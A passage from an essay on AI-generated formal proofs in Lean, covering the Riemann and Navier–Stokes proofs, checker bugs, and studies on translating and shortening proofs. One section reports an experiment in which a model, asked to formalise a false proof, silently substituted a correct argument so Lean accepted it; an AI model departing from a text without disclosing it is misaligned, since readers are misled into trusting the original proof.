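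OpenAI's release shows that the worry is reasonable. Buzzard counts 290 papers with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code with the paper could easily assume that it proved the main theorem. DeMillo and Lipton give a lower figure, 162, for the papers that Lean had verified.

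But this objection is easily answered for the Riemann hypothesis, because people wrote and examined the statement before Claude proved it. DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems, and Alpöge's proof is a clear counterexample.

If people can't check the proof, they must trust the checker, the compiler that built it and the computer that runs it. DeMillo and Lipton point out that researchers found several bugs in Lean's checker in the summer of 2026. Lean and a second checker, nanoda, both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. They add that one false result in a shared library could make anything provable, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

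Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, agrees that the bugs were real and that AI had become very good at finding them. But he writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI system try to exploit one unless somebody asked it to. His remedy was a checker with a proof of its own correctness. This makes a shared mistake much less likely, though someone must still trust the computer and the assumptions behind that proof. DeMillo and Lipton also list the language model among the things people must trust, but the checkers test the finished proof regardless of how the model found it.

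Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified, but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't claim to know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof himself, so more checkers wouldn't meet his standard for knowledge. This is close to Tymoczko's view of the four-colour theorem.

DeMillo and Lipton ask what use an unreadable proof would be, even if the definitions and the checker were perfect, since it conveys only one bit, "verified" or "not verified". In their view, a proof is valuable because people can use its techniques elsewhere. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) reports a similar complaint, that Lean code doesn't convey any purpose.

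That one bit can still matter a great deal when thousands of results depend on it. DeMillo and Lipton reply that such results were already valid in the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and that nobody goes through the literature removing the "if". But anyone can now use those conclusions without the "if". Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, also values something other than insight. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cares that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science.

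An unreadable proof may also be a step towards a readable one. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that a proof that is hard to follow may have shorter, clearer equivalents, which a program could find by introducing definitions for repeated patterns. Even the readable edition of Sernau's version was about 58 times shorter than Alpöge's. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to the zeta functions of further number systems, though its result depended on three published theorems that it had not formalised. People working with AI could therefore reuse the technique almost at once, but DeMillo and Lipton may still be right for now about whether a graduate student could do so without AI.

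AI can produce proofs at almost no cost, but people have limited time to read them. DeMillo and Lipton object that OpenAI left mathematicians to sort through hundreds of papers without pay. As a test, they propose that a company choose one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain it and answer questions.

This is their strongest point, and some supporters of formal proof share the concern. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are optimistic about AI but warn that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. Alpöge's release was easier on readers because it was a single important result with a named author who promised to write it up and speak about it. The volunteers who compiled the code and compared the statements also took part in a social process, though not the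 one DeMillo and Lipton had in mind. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the process would lead.

Formal checking can also save readers time. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis appeared, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About ninety people then used AI agents to translate it into Lean, and McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

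## The Navier–Stokes proof: translating between formal steps and prose

The people who translated the 940-page proof into Lean found its false statements because they translated it as written. A translator who is free to depart from the text may never notice such errors. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof of the same theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations. Lean accepted the formal proof, but its argument differs from the paper's in at least two places.

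The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI proved that a fluid starting at rest can develop one if a suitable smooth force acts on it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the result establishes two statements in the official problem, either of which would settle it, but OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

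Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing it in Lean and checking it.

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares those 17 hours with a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a 40-hour week. Cook supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so the 166-page paper would need 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours of human work. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison is between hours of labour and elapsed time, but the saving is very large on any reasonable assumption.

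### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the paper with the Lean code. Their simplest mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns a smooth function F on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. The average of F is zero. The lemma treats F as a rate of change in one fixed direction and recovers the function that changes at that rate, written N⁻¹F. It then limits how large that function and its derivatives can be:

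- **Paper:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- **Lean:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m, and C and K are constants that may depend on m. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean code uses m + 5.

Both arguments split F into waves, each with a pair of whole-number frequencies j and k, and divide each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)j + k. This number can be very small. For j = 12 and k = −5 it is about −0.03, so the division greatly enlarges that wave. In general, the division can multiply a wave's size by up to a constant times its frequency. Four extra derivatives of F give a bound proportional to 1/frequency⁴, which the division weakens to 1/frequency³, so the paper sums 1/(1 + frequency)³ over all pairs. The number of pairs with a frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the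 total behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. The Lean proof sums 1/(1 + frequency)⁴ instead, so it needs a fifth derivative.

Lean's bound is weaker because it requires more derivatives of F. But all the related Lean code uses five derivatives, so the theorem doesn't depend on the stronger bound. The paper's count is also correct, given its limit on how much the division can enlarge a wave, so the mismatch doesn't reveal a mistake. However, anyone who wants to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere must check the paper's argument, because the Lean proof is no evidence for that bound.

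In the second mismatch, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both a bound and the argument for it. The bound limits the effect of the difference in pressure between two solutions. In the paper, it depends on the size of the difference in velocity, while in the Lean proof it also depends on how steeply that difference varies. Neither bound clearly implies the other. The paper relies on a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operations it uses to calculate pressure from velocity. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem, which it combines with an inequality about derivatives.

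Bastounis and colleagues also gave both passages to GPT-6 Astra and told it they suspected a mistranslation. It described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. They then had to compare the paper and the code by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. They expect there are more mismatches.

### How a wrong argument can pass

A small experiment by the same authors shows why Lean's acceptance of a translation is weak evidence that the original proof is correct. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, but the expression equals 1 there. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the translation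 would conclude that the false proof was correct.

A model that formalises a proof in this way revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks that the code proves the theorem but doesn't compare the code with the text. If the text contains an error, the model can only succeed by departing from it. A list of every departure would help readers find such errors, but Lean accepts the code without one.

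Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem is correct, but they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. OpenAI had described its code as formalising "the results presented" in the paper, which is compatible with their findings, but readers may wrongly assume that the code covers the arguments too. At the two points they examined, the paper does not faithfully explain the Lean proof. In this respect it resembles the rebuilt explanations of lathe plans, which could give a good reason for a setting that the planner had chosen in another way.

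### A limit on faithful translation

The same authors prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest whole number for which a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers. It then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and remarks that

(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

The remark is trivial if r, the smallest n for which the equation has no solution, exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, r doesn't exist, and in their view a faithful translator should then refuse to translate the remark.

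Lean doesn't enforce this refusal. Suppose the equation is x + y = n, which always has the solution x = n and y = 0. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the code makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem about 1. The 0 is an artificial value, like the one Mathlib gives the zeta function at 1.

For equations with nine or more unknowns besides n, no program can always determine whether the smallest n exists. This holds even for a program that is given correct answers to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no ordinary program can always answer. Bastounis and colleagues construct versions of unlimited difficulty by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n.

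This result leaves open whether OpenAI's 166-page paper can be translated, because it concerns an infinite family of texts and not any single one. General results about proof length likewise didn't settle how long the Pythagorean triples proof had to be. The result also applies only to a translator that must either translate or refuse each text. A translator that may answer "I don't know" can avoid mistakes by leaving some texts undecided.

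A translator could also avoid the problem in this example by making the textbook's assumption explicit and writing "if there is such an n, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". Lean would accept this without anyone having to know whether n exists, and the translation would not hide a false assumption behind the number 0. The hard problem is checking what the author took for granted, which most people would not expect a translator to do.

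Practical failures are a better guide to current risks. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined one book for which Meta reported that 56 per cent of the target statements had succeeded. He could not find a statement without a fatal error. Errors in the statements themselves are more serious than a change of argument.

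### Putting Lean's steps into words

Translating a Lean proof back into English could give readers an account of the argument that Lean checked, but somebody must still confirm that the English matches the code. *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025) describes a method for doing this that combines fixed templates with a language model.

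A Lean proof consists largely of commands called tactics, each of which changes the facts available or what remains to be proved. The researchers wrote one or more templates for each tactic. The template for introducing an assumption is "Assume that [hypothesis]. From now on, we will show that [goal]." MYCIN's templates worked similarly, but its programmers also wrote the phrases that filled the blanks, whereas here a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplies them. It can use a library of plain descriptions of Mathlib's theorems and definitions, which a model wrote in advance, so the text need not refer to a theorem by a label such as "Nat.add_assoc".

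Printing every step would make the result unreadable, so the program arranges the steps in a tree and summarises the tree from the bottom up. For example, in a proof that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, the assumptions are a = r + r and b = s + s. The intermediate goal a + b = (r + s) + (r + s) has three tactics attached to it, which rewrite the equation. The model first condenses these three steps into a short proof of the equation, then uses that summary in the proof of the whole theorem.

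The first author graded the wording of 1,242 separate steps from 38 proofs.

| Method | Steps worded correctly | Steps with false information |
|---|---|---|
| Templates and library | 89% | 5% |
| Templates only | 83% | 8% |
| Library only | 54% | 3% |
| Neither | 53% | 4% |

Templates helped mainly by making the model include relevant information and omit the rest. Without them the model made fewer false statements, but only because it gave less information. Even with both aids, the unsummarised text for an average proof of 33 steps would still contain false information in one or two steps.

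To test the summaries, Hattori and colleagues took 17 proofs from a calculus textbook and formalised them by hand, keeping the original structure as far as possible. They listed 108 key points in the textbook versions, such as the variables introduced, the theorems used and the intermediate results. The generated proofs captured 87 points fully and 11 partly, and missed 10. Counting each partly captured point as half gives a score of 86 per cent.

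When the model summarised all the steps at once, it scored 83 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when it summarised along the tree. But four of the 17 proofs summarised all at once contained serious logical faults or reasoning that wasn't in the original. The researchers found no such problems when the model summarised along the tree. The scores miss this method's main advantage because they count what a text includes without penalising what it adds.

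It also doesn't measure how well anyone understood the proofs. One textbook proof shows in four sentences that zero is the greatest lower bound of the positive numbers. The generated version captures the argument but also explains that the set of positive numbers isn't empty, since it contains 1. The test was also favourable because the Lean proofs already followed a textbook author's plan, whereas a prover's own output has no such plan for a program to recover.

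### Training a model to shorten proofs

Provers often produce far more steps than an argument needs. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) blame training that rewards a correct proof however long it is. Their example is a Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the version in ordinary mathematical language. That ratio is within the range of 10 to 20 reported for the early system AUTOMATH, but one olympiad problem can't establish a typical one.

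ProofOptimizer first removes tactics that change nothing. A fairly small language model then proposes shorter versions of the proof, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. The program keeps the shortest valid version and repeats the process.

The researchers trained the model to simplify proofs without human-written examples of good simplifications. They started with 145,000 machine-made proofs and had the model suggest four shorter versions of each. They trained it on valid suggestions that were at least a fifth shorter than the original, then repeated the cycle with the shortened proofs. They trained another version of the model by rewarding it in proportion to how much it shortened each proof.

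The table gives the results of repeated shortening. Length is in tokens, the small units of code that the researchers counted.

| Source of the problems | Proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly school competitions | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87% |
| PutnamBench, a university competition | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57% |
| 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 4 | 22,665 | 11,737 | 49% |

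The last column weights every proof equally, so it is higher than the change in average length where short proofs shrank most. The first olympiad proof became 44 per cent shorter. If its character count fell by the same proportion, the Lean version would still be about nine times as long as the ordinary one.

Gu and colleagues wanted shorter proofs partly because people find long ones hard to understand, but they tested length, running time and usefulness for training other models, not readability. More than a quarter of the shortened proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast. Others ran much more slowly, because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short command to try every case. A reader also learns less from such a command about why the theorem is true. The method can use any measure of simplicity that a computer can calculate, but using it to make proofs clearer would require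 a reliable measure of clarity.

### Keeping the prose and running the formal proof

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written proof on the screen and uses Lean in the background. One of its theorems is that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. The reader can choose x with a slider, and each step of the proof shows its calculations for that value. At x = 5, x² − 1 is 24, which is 4 × 6. At x = 2, it is 3, which is prime, and the program marks the steps that fail. The reader can see that x must be greater than 2 because the factor x − 1 is 1 when x = 2.

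Readers can also click a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on and which later ones use it. MYCIN's HOW command let users trace a conclusion back in a similar way, but it could not try the same argument on another patient.

To build such a page, a coding agent writes a Lean proof that follows the written one in the same order, and a language model links the corresponding steps. The program runs the Lean proof on the chosen number and inserts the resulting values into sentences the model has prepared. Lean calculates the values, but the links and the wording can still be wrong. In one proof, the program recovered 19 of 22 dependencies correctly. In another, about odd numbers, the text factored n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof substituted 2k + 1 for n. This mismatch, a smaller version of the one in the Navier–Stokes proof, prevents the program from linking the steps.

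Sixteen computer science students tried the system. Each studied one pair of theorems with it and another pair with an ordinary written proof and the chatbot Gemini, for 15 minutes each. They then described the proofs and answered questions from memory.

| Measure | Explorable proofs | Written proof and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor preferred the description, first pair of theorems | 77.5% of comparisons | 22.5% |
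| Instructor preferred the description, second pair | 90% of comparisons | 10% |
| Average correctness of other answers, out of 3 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Steps put in the right position in a scrambled proof | 59% | 64% |

The graders didn't know which system a student had used. The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance, so the system didn't help students remember the order of the steps. Thirteen of the 16 preferred it, but they were not significantly more likely to say they would use it in future.

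This is better evidence of understanding than the difficulty ratings in many earlier studies, because the students had to explain the proofs and answer questions about them. But the sample was small, and the proofs were short pieces of algebra. The researchers also had to revise their prompts several times to prepare one set of proofs. The students rated the worked examples among the most useful features, and the study can't separate their effect from that of Lean, so a textbook with well-chosen examples might have helped just as much. Kambhamettu and colleagues don't claim that the current system can handle research mathematics.

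### Farmer's prediction

Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, expects AI to be much better at turning ordinary proofs into formal ones than at the reverse, which he calls autoexplanation. A program can easily put formal steps into English, he says, but the English will still serve to certify the theorem and may not communicate the main ideas. To explain a proof well, the writer must understand both its readers and its place in mathematics.

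The proofs of autumn 2026 give this prediction some support. OpenAI's model formalised the Navier–Stokes theorem in 17 hours. The Riemann proof had to be translated the other way, from formal steps into prose. In the first ten days, people working with AI produced guides that explained the plan but took many of the hardest steps on trust. The two proofs differ too much in length and difficulty for this to be a fair test, and the guides show that AI can help explain a new argument, even if a complete explanation takes longer.

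The experiments with undergraduate proofs are weak evidence against Farmer. Most of them started from a textbook or written proof that already contained a person's plan. Hattrori and colleagues also produced a clear account of Mathlib's proof that there are infinitely many primes, without giving the model a written version. But this is one of the best-known proofs in mathematics, and it was almost certainly in the model's training data.

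Another reason for the imbalance is that a model can use Lean to check its formal proofs thousands of times a day, while no program can reliably check whether a person would understand an explanation. With a good automatic test of understanding, explanation might improve quickly. Given Farmer's argument about context and audience, such a test would probably be hard to build, but it may still be possible.

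The Navier–Stokes mismatches also complicate the easier half of Farmer's prediction, that formalisation would succeed at certifying a traditional proof. OpenAI's Lean code certified the theorem but not all the arguments in the paper.

Farmer himself proposes writing definitions and theorems in formal logic but letting people prove them in ordinary prose. He applied this approach to the theory of monoids, a simple kind of algebraic structure, with 51 proofs in the traditional style. It gives up the assurance of a complete mechanical check, but formal statements could be useful even when a Lean proof exists. If OpenAI had printed a formal statement beside each lemma in its paper, a program could have compared it with the code and found that one required four extra derivatives and the other five.
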